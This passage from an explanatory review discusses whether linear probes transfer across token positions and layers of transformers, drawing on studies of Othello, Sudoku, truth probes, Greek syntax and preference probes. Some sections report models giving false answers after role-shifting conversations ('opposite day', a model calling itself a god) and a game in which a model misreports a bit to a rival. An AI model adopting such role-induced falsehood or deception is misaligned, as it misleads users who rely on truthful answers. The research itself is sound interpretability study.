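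Suppose the difference between a singular and a plural subject points along one direction at position 10 and along an unrelated one at position 11. A unit whose weights match the first direction would respond to the subject's number at position 10 but not at position 11. The model could devote a separate unit to each position, which would be wasteful. It could also use one unit whose weights are the sum of all the directions. With n unrelated directions of equal length and equal independent noise, this unit keeps only 1/√n of the separation between singular and plural, or a tenth for 100 positions. Training should therefore favour a code that the same weights can read at any position. The case for a fixed readout in brains is similar, but there the fixed weights are an assumption, whereas in a transformer they are part of the design. (Different layers have different weights, so the argument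 doesn't cover transfer between layers.)

A model trained on the board game Othello fits this prediction. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move can flip the opponent's discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied an eight-layer transformer that had learned to predict legal moves from earlier moves. For each layer, they trained one linear probe on positions throughout the game. When they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was, the best probe was right 99.6% of the time. They didn't transfer a probe from one move to another, but a single set of weights could hardly have done so well if the code had changed much during the game.

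When the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", linear probes reached only about 75% accuracy, because "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A probe trained to separate black from white only on Black's turns would rank them in the wrong order on White's turns. Scores in the grid would alternate between above and below chance, as they do for an oscillating source, even though the code for "mine" never changed. Whether a code looks stable or reversed can thus depend on which variable the researcher labels.

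### Information that moves to another position

Attention is the main exception to the shared-weights argument. When an attention head copies information from one position to another, it multiplies the vector by fixed matrices on the way. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes out the result for a small transformer. After one head has copied token b from position j to position i, where the text has token a, the vector at i is

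x = e(a) + p(i) + M [ e(b) + p(j) ]

Here e is the vector for a token, p is the vector for a position, and M combines the head's matrices. The copy of token b lies along M e(b) rather than e(b). After a second head, the vector at one position can be a sum of eight such terms, each in its own subspace.

A probe that detects "cat" at the word itself may therefore fail at a later position, even though an attention head has copied the word there. But the head applies the same M wherever it copies the word, so a probe trained at one of these later positions should work at the others. The generalization matrix should have one patch for the word's own position and another for all the positions the head copies it to, rather than a band along the diagonal. The code depends more on whether a position holds the word itself or a copy made by this head than on the position's number. If different heads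 copy the word in different sentences, the code can also depend on the context.

In the Othello model, heads in the first layer copy earlier moves to later positions. Nanda and colleagues compared the vector that a head writes for a played square with their probe's direction for "empty". The cosine averaged −0.862 over 60 squares, so the vector for a played square points largely away from "empty". The head's matrices produce this vector from the move alone, so its direction doesn't depend on where in the game the head writes it.

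Separate directions also let one position hold several words without mixing them up, much as the brain keeps neighbouring speech sounds in different patterns. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), separate probes decode a sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the single vector at its final full stop.

Shared weights don't strictly rule out a code that changes with position either. The vector at each position can include information about the position, and f is nonlinear, so a unit's response to the subject's number can depend on whether the position signal is also strong enough. The model could then read different codes at different positions, but it would need extra units to do so.

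Activity at later positions also reflects more preceding text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured the activity of two language models on ordinary text. Its dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways the activity vectors vary, grew steadily with position. The correlation between vectors a given distance apart also depended on where in the text they were. Up to 80% of a vector's variance lay within the space spanned by the vectors at the previous 500 positions.

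These results show that activity as a whole changes along a text, but the code for any particular variable may stay the same. Murray and colleagues found that firing in monkeys changed throughout the delay while the representation of the memory stayed stable. Extra content can still lower a probe's performance by acting as noise. If a probe has an AUC of 0.92 early in a text and the noise in its output later doubles, the AUC falls to 0.76 even if the pattern difference doesn't rotate. As with brain recordings, only a comparison with the diagonal would show how much of the loss comes from the transfer.

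### A probe tested along whole Sudoku solutions

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) directly tested transfer across positions in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on worked Sudoku solutions, in which almost every token places one digit in one cell. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

They trained 243 probes, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, to predict whether that row, column or box already contained the digit. The training data came from 5,120 puzzles and only from the token that marks the end of the clues. They then tested the probes on 1,280 other puzzles, at that token and, without retraining, at every later one. Because the grid fills up as the model works, they updated the probes' correct answers at each step.

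At the end of the clues, the probes for a digit in the middle layers were right about all 27 rows, columns and boxes at once in 100% of cases. This share fell towards zero as the solution progressed, but the AUC of the same probes stayed at about 1.0 throughout in layers 4 to 7 and dipped only to about 0.98 in layer 8.

The first measure is very strict, since even if each of the 27 answers were independently right 90% of the time, all 27 would be right only 6% of the time. Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the measure's collapse to fixed thresholds. By the end, almost every digit is present in almost every row, column and box, so the threshold that worked best on a sparse grid no longer does.

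The scores must also have shifted, as they did for the alert animal in the earlier example. At an AUC of 1.0, the scores for present and absent digits don't overlap, so if only the frequency of the two answers had changed, a threshold between them would have kept working. The pattern differences kept enough of their direction for one set of weights to work from the first step to the last, but no single threshold worked throughout.

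This is good evidence for a stable code across positions, though only in a small model of one puzzle. Kniazev and Fijalkow also showed that the model uses these directions. When they changed the activity at the end of the clues to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, the model's top prediction changed in about 99% of cases.

### Positions where there is nothing to read

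Sentences are harder to test than puzzles because the information may not exist yet at an earlier word. At "Boston" in "Boston is in the US", for example, nothing has been claimed yet that could be true or false. No probe could do well there, so a low score isn't evidence of a different code. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect truth at the last token still give confident answers at earlier words such as "the", "city" and "of", but this confidence isn't evidence that the model already encodes whether the statement is true.

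The information can also exist without being in a usable form at every token. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) examined how models infer a task from examples in the text. The models remained somewhat sensitive to the task throughout, but only certain tokens held representations that researchers could transfer to another context. The method changed one token and one layer at a time, so it could have missed representations spread over several tokens or layers.

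A cleaner test would compare positions with the same role. For instance, a researcher could always read the vector at the answer to a question and vary only how much text comes before the question.

### Statements of fact over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues used this kind of design in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter language model, yes-or-no questions, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". Using the vectors at the answer token for general questions, they trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. They then put a conversation before the questions and tested the same probe after each exchange.

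For each question, they subtracted the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's score, then summed the differences. Like the AUC, this margin does not change when both answers' scores shift equally. A negative margin means the probe mostly ranks the answers in the wrong order.

In a warm-up experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for false answers. The probe's ranking reversed, and the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe might therefore have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, not which was factual. Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the probe had to separate factual from non-factual answers in both cases.

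The researchers then gave Gemma two longer conversations from other sources, presented as if Gemma had written the model's side. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

| Questions | Model's accuracy with no conversation | Model's accuracy after the conversation | Ranking by the probe after the conversation |
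|---|---|---|---|
| General, consciousness conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% | Mostly preserved |
| About consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Reversed |
| General, chakra conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% | Mostly preserved |
| About chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Reversed |

The ranking also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the ranking switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Adding an exchange in which the model criticized its own claims about chakras partly undid the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing, not a lasting change in what it knows.

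The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, showed the opposite-day reversal but was too inaccurate on the questions about consciousness for the longer test. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and that asking the question may itself change the role the model plays.

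### A changed code or a changed assessment

The probe's ranking did not reverse on the general questions, as it should have if the code for factual statements had reversed, because the probe read them at the same kind of token, after the same conversation and with the same weights. The model's answers changed on the same topics as the probe's ranking. The simplest explanation is that the code stayed stable and the model's assessment of particular statements changed, at least within the role it was playing.

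The Othello model shows how both descriptions can be right. The ranking reversed for some statements if the variable is "true in the world", but the same direction may have carried "true according to the current role" throughout, just as one direction carried "mine" while black and white alternated. Training on opposite-day prompts should have made the probe less dependent on the model's answer, so this role-based variable isn't simply that answer. A useful next test would check, question by question, whether the ranking reversed exactly where the model's answer changed.

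The preserved ranking for general questions also supports the shared-weights argument, since one set of weights worked both with no earlier text and after a whole conversation. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled general questions after the conversations, though the pattern was similar across the later layers. When they looked for the direction with a method that uses no labels, many of the probes that worked well on general questions without a conversation fell below chance on them after one.

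One result is harder to explain if the code didn't change. The researchers found a direction at the token just before the answer that, with no earlier conversation, pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push moved its answers towards "no". A changed assessment alone wouldn't reverse the effect of a push towards "yes". Perhaps the direction represents "yes is the correct answer", and the model had started giving incorrect answers, as on opposite day. After the consciousness conversation, the push worked much as before. Since this direction came from a different token, it doesn't directly test the code that the factuality probe used.

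When the content really has changed, researchers should update the labels, as Kniazev and Fijalkow did for their Sudoku grids. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), researchers used a probe to read the type of the most recent bracket still open. When they replaced a bracket with one of another type, the probe's accuracy at that position was 100% against the altered sequence's labels and 0% against the original's. Someone who kept the original labels would have concluded that the code had broken down.

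### Probes that learn the wrong variable

A transferred probe can also reverse when neither the code nor the model's assessment has changed, because the probe learned a different variable that happened to match the label during training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements without "not" and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the AUC on negated statements was close to 0, although the probes were nearly perfect on the original kind. In the middle layers, they worked on both. A natural explanation is that the early layers represent whether two things belong together, such as a city and its country. This variable matches truth in statements like "Paris is in France" but is the opposite of truth in statements like "Paris is not in France".

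Training a new probe for each condition doesn't solve this problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a prompt states a bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could have learned either. On rival trials they are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for the bit and the required answer must add up to 1.

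Jayabahu varied the instructions given to one model, Llama-3.1-8B, without changing its weights. Under one version of the instructions, a probe newly trained on ally trials had an AUC of 0.080 for the bit on rival trials, while a probe trained under a reference instruction and carried over had an AUC of 0.986. Both were perfect on new ally trials. Across 14 versions, the AUC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for newly trained probes, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 for the one carried over. The apparent reversals therefore came from retraining the probe, since the carried-over probe's direction could still be used to read the bit.

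In another version of the game, Jayabahu trained probes on ally and rival trials together, so the bit and the required answer no longer always matched. These probes had an AUC of 1.000 for the bit on rival trials in the final layer. They also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement.

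## Carrying a probe from one layer to another in transformers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector that it receives. If h(l) is the vector at some token after l layers, and F is what the next layer computes, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + F

Average this over the texts of each class and subtract, and the pattern difference follows the same rule:

d(l+1) = d(l) + g

Here g is the difference between the next layer's average outputs for the two classes. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. This rule doesn't apply to firing neurons. The residual stream alone therefore produces some transfer between nearby layers of a transformer, and a researcher needs to know how much before drawing conclusions from a generalization matrix.

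### What the residual stream predicts

Suppose that every layer adds a piece of length 1 to the pattern difference between texts about cats and texts about dogs, always at right angles to the earlier pieces, and that no layer cancels anything. After k layers the difference has length √k. For an earlier layer j and a later layer k,

cos θ = √(j/k)

Layers 4 and 16 are then 60 degrees apart, but layers 29 and 32 are only 18 degrees apart. The table gives the AUCs, assuming the noise is 1 in every direction.

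| Trained at | Tested at layer 4 | Tested at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Layer 16 | 0.76 | 0.998 |

A probe carried forward keeps its original score because the difference it learned is still present in the later layers. A probe carried backward does worse because it puts three quarters of its squared weight on directions that the earlier layers haven't written to. Under the strict rule, the backward cell would count as evidence of a dynamic code (its score of 0.76 is below both 0.92 and 0.998), although no layer has replaced or removed anything.

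In real models, a probe carried forward works less well, because later layers also write other information to the residual stream, and some of it lands on the directions that the probe reads and acts as noise. Elhage and colleagues expect heavy demand for space in the stream, since a typical feed-forward layer has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions. They also saw hints that some units and attention heads free up space by reading information and writing its negative.

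Later layers must write a larger change to reverse a difference than to erase it. If the early layers have put a difference of 2 along some direction, the later ones must write −2 to erase it and −4 to fully reverse it. A below-chance score between layers would therefore be more surprising than a merely low one.

A probe's threshold transfers between layers less reliably than its direction, because the average vector changes with depth and vectors tend to grow longer. At 4.5% growth per layer, for example, they triple in length in 25 layers. If a probe with a threshold of 2 gives average scores of 3 for cats and 1 for dogs, tripling would raise those averages to 9 and 3, and the probe would label nearly everything "cat". If the noise also triples, the AUC stays the same. The growth has little effect on the model itself, because each layer rescales the vector before using it.

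A change of format between layers need not cause problems for a transformer. The weights of layer 20 read only the input to layer 20, so training can fit them to whatever format that input has. A change of format across token positions would cause problems, because the same weights have to read every position. Turning a pattern to a new direction does use some of a layer's capacity, which creates a mild pressure to leave patterns unchanged. But the worry that motivated much of the work on brains, about how downstream areas could read a changing code, largely disappears between layers.

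### What a separate probe at each layer misses

Researchers who compare layers usually train a new probe at each one and plot its accuracy against depth. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, did this for 25 language models. They trained classifiers to predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. With a linear classifier, accuracy for the dictionary form began at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 in nearly all cases.

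As in the cat and dog example, quite different codes can produce the same flat curve. Inflection could be encoded along one direction that lasts through all 32 layers of a model, or along 32 unrelated directions, one in each layer. The flat curve therefore doesn't show that the code is stable.

The falling curve is ambiguous too. Li and Subramani also trained small neural networks as classifiers, and these lost less accuracy in the later layers, so part of the information about the word had become harder to read with a weighted sum. This shows what kind of classifier each layer needs, but not whether two layers could share one. A probe from layer 2 might do as well at layer 25 as that layer's own linear probe, which would mean the old pattern had survived under more noise, or it might fail completely.

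Accuracy curves can also mislead a researcher about which layer to use. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the truth probes that failed on negated statements came from early layers, where accuracy on simple statements was as high as in any later layer.

### Word order in three Greek models

Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, applied King and Dehaene's method to the layers of language models. Information about sentence structure is easiest to decode in the middle layers and becomes harder to decode towards the last ones. They wanted to know whether this happens because the information weakens or because its format changes.

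They chose Greek because its articles and noun endings can mark the subject, so the word order can vary. In the Greek version of "The teacher that the student likes is leaving", the inner clause can put its subject first ("that the student likes") or its verb first ("that likes the student") without changing who likes whom. The researchers call the first order canonical and the second non-canonical. They generated sentences from templates so that the two in each pair contained the same words. The main experiment used 128 sentences, and a check used 1,024.

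The main model was Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek and English model built on Llama 3.1. The other two were variants of it, one trained to follow instructions and the other adapted to Greek financial text. For each sentence and layer, Zacharopoulos and colleagues summarized the activity at all tokens after the word for "that" by its mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how much the values tend toward extremes). They then used logistic regression, another linear classifier, to predict the word order from these four numbers.

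Decoding was above chance from the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined towards chance in the last layers. It was necessarily at chance on the tokens up to "that", because the two versions are identical up to there and the model processes text from left to right. In the matrix, probes trained on any layer from roughly 5 to 19 transferred well to the other layers in that range.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues pooled the data from layers 20 to 31, trained a single probe on them and tested it on each layer from 0 to 19. Its AUC was significantly below 0.5 over a continuous run of early layers (p < 0.01). The signs of the probes' weights also flipped near layer 22, so features that predicted the non-canonical order in earlier layers predicted the canonical order in later ones. The researchers conclude that the late layers recode word order towards the canonical form rather than only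 losing information about it.

### A reversal or a shift

In those early layers, the late probe classified 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences and 98.0% of the canonical sentences as canonical. It gave nearly every sentence the same label, so its accuracy was at chance (49.3%).

A shift in the average activity is enough to do that. Suppose the scores of both classes have a standard deviation of 1, and the late probe, with its threshold at 0, gives averages of 0.2 for canonical sentences and −0.2 for non-canonical ones. Suppose also that every score is 2.3 higher in the early layers. The probe would then label 99.4% of canonical sentences and 98.2% of non-canonical ones as canonical, although canonical sentences would still score higher on average. These percentages are close to the published ones with the classes swapped.

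The swap is weak evidence of a reversal. In the bell-curve model, rates of 98.0% and 99.3% place the average scores 2.05 and 2.46 standard deviations on the canonical side of the threshold. The non-canonical sentences therefore score slightly higher, which implies an AUC of about 0.39. But with about 64 sentences of each kind, the gap between the two percentages is less than one sentence per layer. The main evidence that the order reversed is the below-chance AUC, which uses every sentence's score, and the 99.3% adds almost nothing to it.

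Zacharopoulos and colleagues discuss three rival explanations. They argue that a simple loss of information would leave transfer near chance and not push 99.3% of sentences towards one label. Compression of the features could push them that way, but they think it is unlikely to change the sign of all four features together. They also argue that a probe that merely didn't fit the early layers should make noisy, variable errors, but these errors were almost deterministic.

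The first and third replies don't work because both treat the lopsided labelling as evidence of reversal. A probe with little information and a badly placed threshold would produce the same near-certain errors. The second reply is better, but the sign change isn't independent of the below-chance AUC. If the late weights have the opposite signs from the early ones, poor ranking on the early layers largely follows.

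The late layers held little that a linear probe could decode, so noise may have considerably affected the weights of the probe trained on them. This matters a great deal with only four features, because a random direction in n dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±1/√n with any given direction, which is ±0.5 for n = 4. If the early layers separate the two orders by 2 standard deviations, a probe with completely random weights would typically get an AUC of about 0.76 or 0.24 there. It would score about the same on all the early layers that share a format, so half of such probes would score below chance on a long run of layers. With all 4,096 numbers of the residual stream, the typical cosine would be ±1/64 and the AUC would stay within about 0.01 of chance.

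Zacharopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern with the 1,024 sentences and in the two other models, so it is less likely to be an accident of one model's weights. These results aren't fully independent confirmation, though, because the three models are closely related and all the sentences come from the same templates.

There is a further problem with the four features, which is that they are not directions in the residual stream. Only the mean is a weighted sum of the activity. The other three can reverse while the underlying pattern stays as it was. Take one coordinate of the stream at two tokens:

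| Layer | Canonical | Non-canonical | Difference | Variance: canonical / non-canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2.25 / 0.25 |
| Late | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.25 / 2.25 |

Between the two layers, the activity at the first token drops by 4 for both word orders. The pattern difference is still (2, 0), so a probe that read the activity directly would have the same AUC at both layers, but a probe that read the variance would rank the sentences in the wrong order. Even a genuine reversal of the four features therefore doesn't establish a reversed code in the sense used for the monkey and mouse recordings.

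A reversed code would not by itself be a move towards the canonical form, because reversal also puts canonical sentences where the non-canonical ones were. The natural test of whether the late layers turn verb-first clauses into subject-first ones would go in the other direction, from early layers to late ones. If they do, a probe trained on early layers should classify the late activity for both kinds of sentence as canonical, after a correction for any general shift. The researchers report reduced transfer in the late layers, with AUCs near chance by the end, which fits a loss of information or a change of format equally well.

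The researchers acknowledge that only an intervention, such as removing the late representations, could settle the question. They also note that "subject first" and "canonical" always coincide in their sentences, so the probe may track either. An easier first step would be to correlate the pattern differences of the full vectors between layers, as Spaak and colleagues did between times. Zacharopoulos and colleagues propose playing the same sentences to people during EEG or MEG to see whether late brain activity shows a similar asymmetry.

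### Readouts borrowed from the last layer

Researchers had already carried readouts between layers for a different purpose. A transformer turns its final vector into a prediction with a fixed matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In 2020, a writer using the name nostalgebraist applied that matrix to the vectors of earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This "logit lens" is in effect one row of a transfer matrix, with the readout taken from the last layer and tested on every other layer.

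It worked reasonably well on the model GPT-2 and badly on several others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, in more than half the layers, the lens often just returned the token that the model had been given. They blame differences in format between layers, and corrected for them with a learned adjustment before the readout:

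adjusted vector = A h + b

Each layer has its own A and b. The vector b corrects for a shift in the mean by adding what the remaining layers would add on average. Because the matrix A can rotate and stretch the activity, it can also correct for a change of direction. Belrose and colleagues trained both to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Given the same vectors, this "tuned lens" gave much better predictions than the logit lens.

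They then tested each layer's adjustment on all the other layers of Pythia 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. For each pair of layers, they measured the transfer penalty, which is how much the prediction error rises when an adjustment trained on one layer is used on another. Penalties were mostly low, especially between neighbouring layers, as one would expect from the residual stream. They were also lower between layers whose activity had similar covariance matrices, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity.

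From about the fifth layer on, two coordinates of the residual stream vary so much that they dominate the rest. Adjustments trained on layers with these outliers and tested on layers without them had higher penalties than those transferred in the opposite direction. The outliers may well be the cause, since a readout trained to compensate for them would be correcting for something absent from the earlier layers, much like the decoder that subtracts a sensor whose noise has changed.

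But Belrose and colleagues measure the penalty against the adjustment's error on its own layer, and an early layer contains less information about the final prediction than a late one. Suppose the error is 4 units for layer 10's own adjustment and 5 for layer 2's. If layer 10's adjustment worked on layer 2 as well as layer 2's own, its penalty would still be 1. Equally good transfer in the other direction would give a penalty of −1. Some of the asymmetry would therefore appear even if the format did not change between layers. Subtracting the error of the test layer's own adjustment instead would remove this part. Researchers compare an off-diagonal AUC with both diagonal cells for the same reason.

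### Linear maps between layers

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted a map for every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 24-layer BERT. They ran 9,000 sentences through each model, recorded the vectors at one random position per sentence, and used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicted the later layer's vector from the earlier one's. For comparison, they used the earlier vector unchanged in place of the later one.

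The fitted maps brought predictions much closer to the full model's. In BERT's first ten layers, an unmapped vector's top prediction was almost never among the full model's ten best tokens. With mapping, the top prediction was among the model's best tokens in 8 to 52% of cases, depending on the layer and how many of those tokens were counted. In GPT-2, mapped vectors matched the model's first choice over 20 percentage points more often than unmapped vectors at every layer up to the 44th.

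Yom Din and colleagues also scored how much of the variance in the later vectors each method explained. The unmapped vectors failed by this measure between most of BERT's layers, but the measure has the same weakness as accuracy. If a coordinate takes the values −1 and 1 at one layer and 2 and 4 at another, a probe reading it would transfer with a perfect AUC, but the variance explained would be −8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean.

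Such maps show that information can remain in a different basis, encoded along different directions. For example, if "cat" and "dog" differ by (2, 0) at layer 5 and by (0, 2) at layer 20, a probe trained at layer 5 can't distinguish them at layer 20. Rotating the layer-20 vectors back by 90 degrees makes the probe work again.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note, show that this happens in practice. They trained a network to describe all the layers of an 18-layer model with one shared list of features. A feature counts as the same across layers if it is active on the same text, even if its direction changes. Most features kept their direction much better than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where they remained strong. The researchers think feed-forward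 layers are one cause of this drift. They compared activity before and after one such layer, and these layers seem to pass on many features unchanged except for their direction.

Why not always fit a map first, then? Because a free map no longer tests for the same code. Apply a map A to a vector h and then a probe with weights w. The score is

w·(A h) = (Aᵀw)·h

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. A carried probe plus a map is thus simply a different probe with the weights Aᵀw, and a suitable A can turn w into any weights at all. If a researcher fits A to make the probe succeed, the whole procedure amounts to training a new probe and fills in the diagonal again. It would even repair a reversed code, by multiplying the activity by −1.

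The maps of Yom Din and colleagues are less flexible than that, because they had to fit the activity as a whole, without any labels for the variable of interest. If a probe works after such a map, the change of format applies to everything in the stream. That result describes the relation between two layers and doesn't show that a direction lasts from one to the other. A good overall fit also doesn't guarantee that a particular probe will work, because a map that explains 90% of the variance could easily lose a single yes-or-no variable in the remaining 10%.

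How much transfer proves depends on how much the researcher adjusts first:

| Adjustment before the probe runs | What good transfer then shows |
|---|---|
| None | The later pattern difference has a sizeable component along the earlier one |
| A shift and a change of length | The same, even if the old threshold no longer fits |
| One rotation for all variables | The angles between the variables' directions are similar in both layers |
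| Any linear map, fitted without labels | The later layer holds the variable in a form that a general linear map can recover |
| Any linear map, fitted to the labels | Both layers hold the information |

Any direction can be rotated into any other, so some rotation will always carry a single variable's probe from one layer to another. Requiring a rotation is a strict test only when the same rotation has to carry several probes at once.

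### Recent measurements across layers

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how far concept directions turn across the layers of 29 models. For each of 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, he took pairs of sentences, only one of which expressed the concept, and computed the pattern difference at every layer. He then divided the layers into regions, each around a depth where the concept was especially easy to separate. The pattern differences at the start and end of a region had an average cosine of 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation error alone would have left the cosine at 0.970, so it can't account for the rotation.

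A probe can still transfer fairly well after a rotation that large. If the classes are 4 standard deviations apart at the end of the region and the noise is equal in all directions, the probe from the start would separate them by 1.14 standard deviations and have an AUC of 0.79. The AUC could instead be 0.21, because Henry ignores the sign of the cosine. He does so because the sign depends on which class a researcher calls positive. That is true at a single layer, but between two layers with the same labels, the sign distinguishes a stable code from a reversed one. His measurements therefore can't confirm or contradict the Greek result.

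In his first version, Henry recommended taking a probe from the layer just after a region, where the direction appeared to have settled. In the revised version, he compared these layers with others at a similar depth and found that they outperformed the others in only 53% of cases, no better than chance. Later layers were generally better, whether or not they came just after a region.

Because rotation does not always predict how well a probe transfers, it is best to report both. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does so for probes carried to the same layer of a successor model. It compares the carried probe's AUC on the successor with its AUC on the original model and with the AUC of a probe trained on the successor. It separately reports the angle between the two models' directions.

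The best recent example of a full matrix from a large model comes from research on preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between two tasks, and calculated from its choices how strongly it favoured each one. They trained linear probes to predict this score from the vector at the end of a task's text, at 20 layers from the 2nd to the 59th, and tested each probe at all 20. They measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual preference, which isn't affected by a shift in the vectors' mean or a change in their overall length.

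When a probe was trained and tested on the same layer, the correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It climbed smoothly to 0.825 at layer 32 and declined slowly after that. From about layer 26 onwards, a probe trained on any layer worked nearly as well on any other. Probes transferred poorly between the early and late layers in both directions, and the weights of early and late probes were close to orthogonal.

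Gilg and colleagues describe the result as a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. The late block is indeed stable, but the simple sum from the start of this section would have produced one too. It predicts a cosine of 0.70 between layers 29 and 59, and 0.95 between layers 29 and 32. Gilg and colleagues report at least 0.5 across the late block and at least 0.8 between neighbouring probes. Nothing in these figures requires the model to protect the preference direction actively. (The comparison is rough, because they compared weights, and estimation error pushes weights apart.)

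The break between early and late layers is the more informative finding, since the sum doesn't predict it. Under the sum, layers 17 and 29 should have a cosine of 0.77, and probes carried forward should keep working. Later layers may cancel the early pattern, or they may add so much else that the early probes can't detect it through the noise. The early probes may also read something different from the later ones. A probe at layer 2 may do well by picking up a task's topic, since the model prefers some topics to others, while later probes may read something closer to the preference itself.

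Gilg and colleagues also tested where the model uses the direction. They added the probe's weights to the activity at one task's tokens and subtracted them at the other's. At layer 23, this raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. The effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26 and collapsed above layer 35. So the code was most stable, and decoding best, mainly in layers where this intervention had little effect on the choice. Perhaps the model has already retrieved the information it uses for the choice from the tasks' tokens before those layers.

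In a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the preference was even easier to decode, with a correlation of 0.946, but in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, pushing along the probe's direction hardly changed the choices at any of the six layers tested. Gilg and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Earlier work found that such models respond weakly to a push along a single direction.
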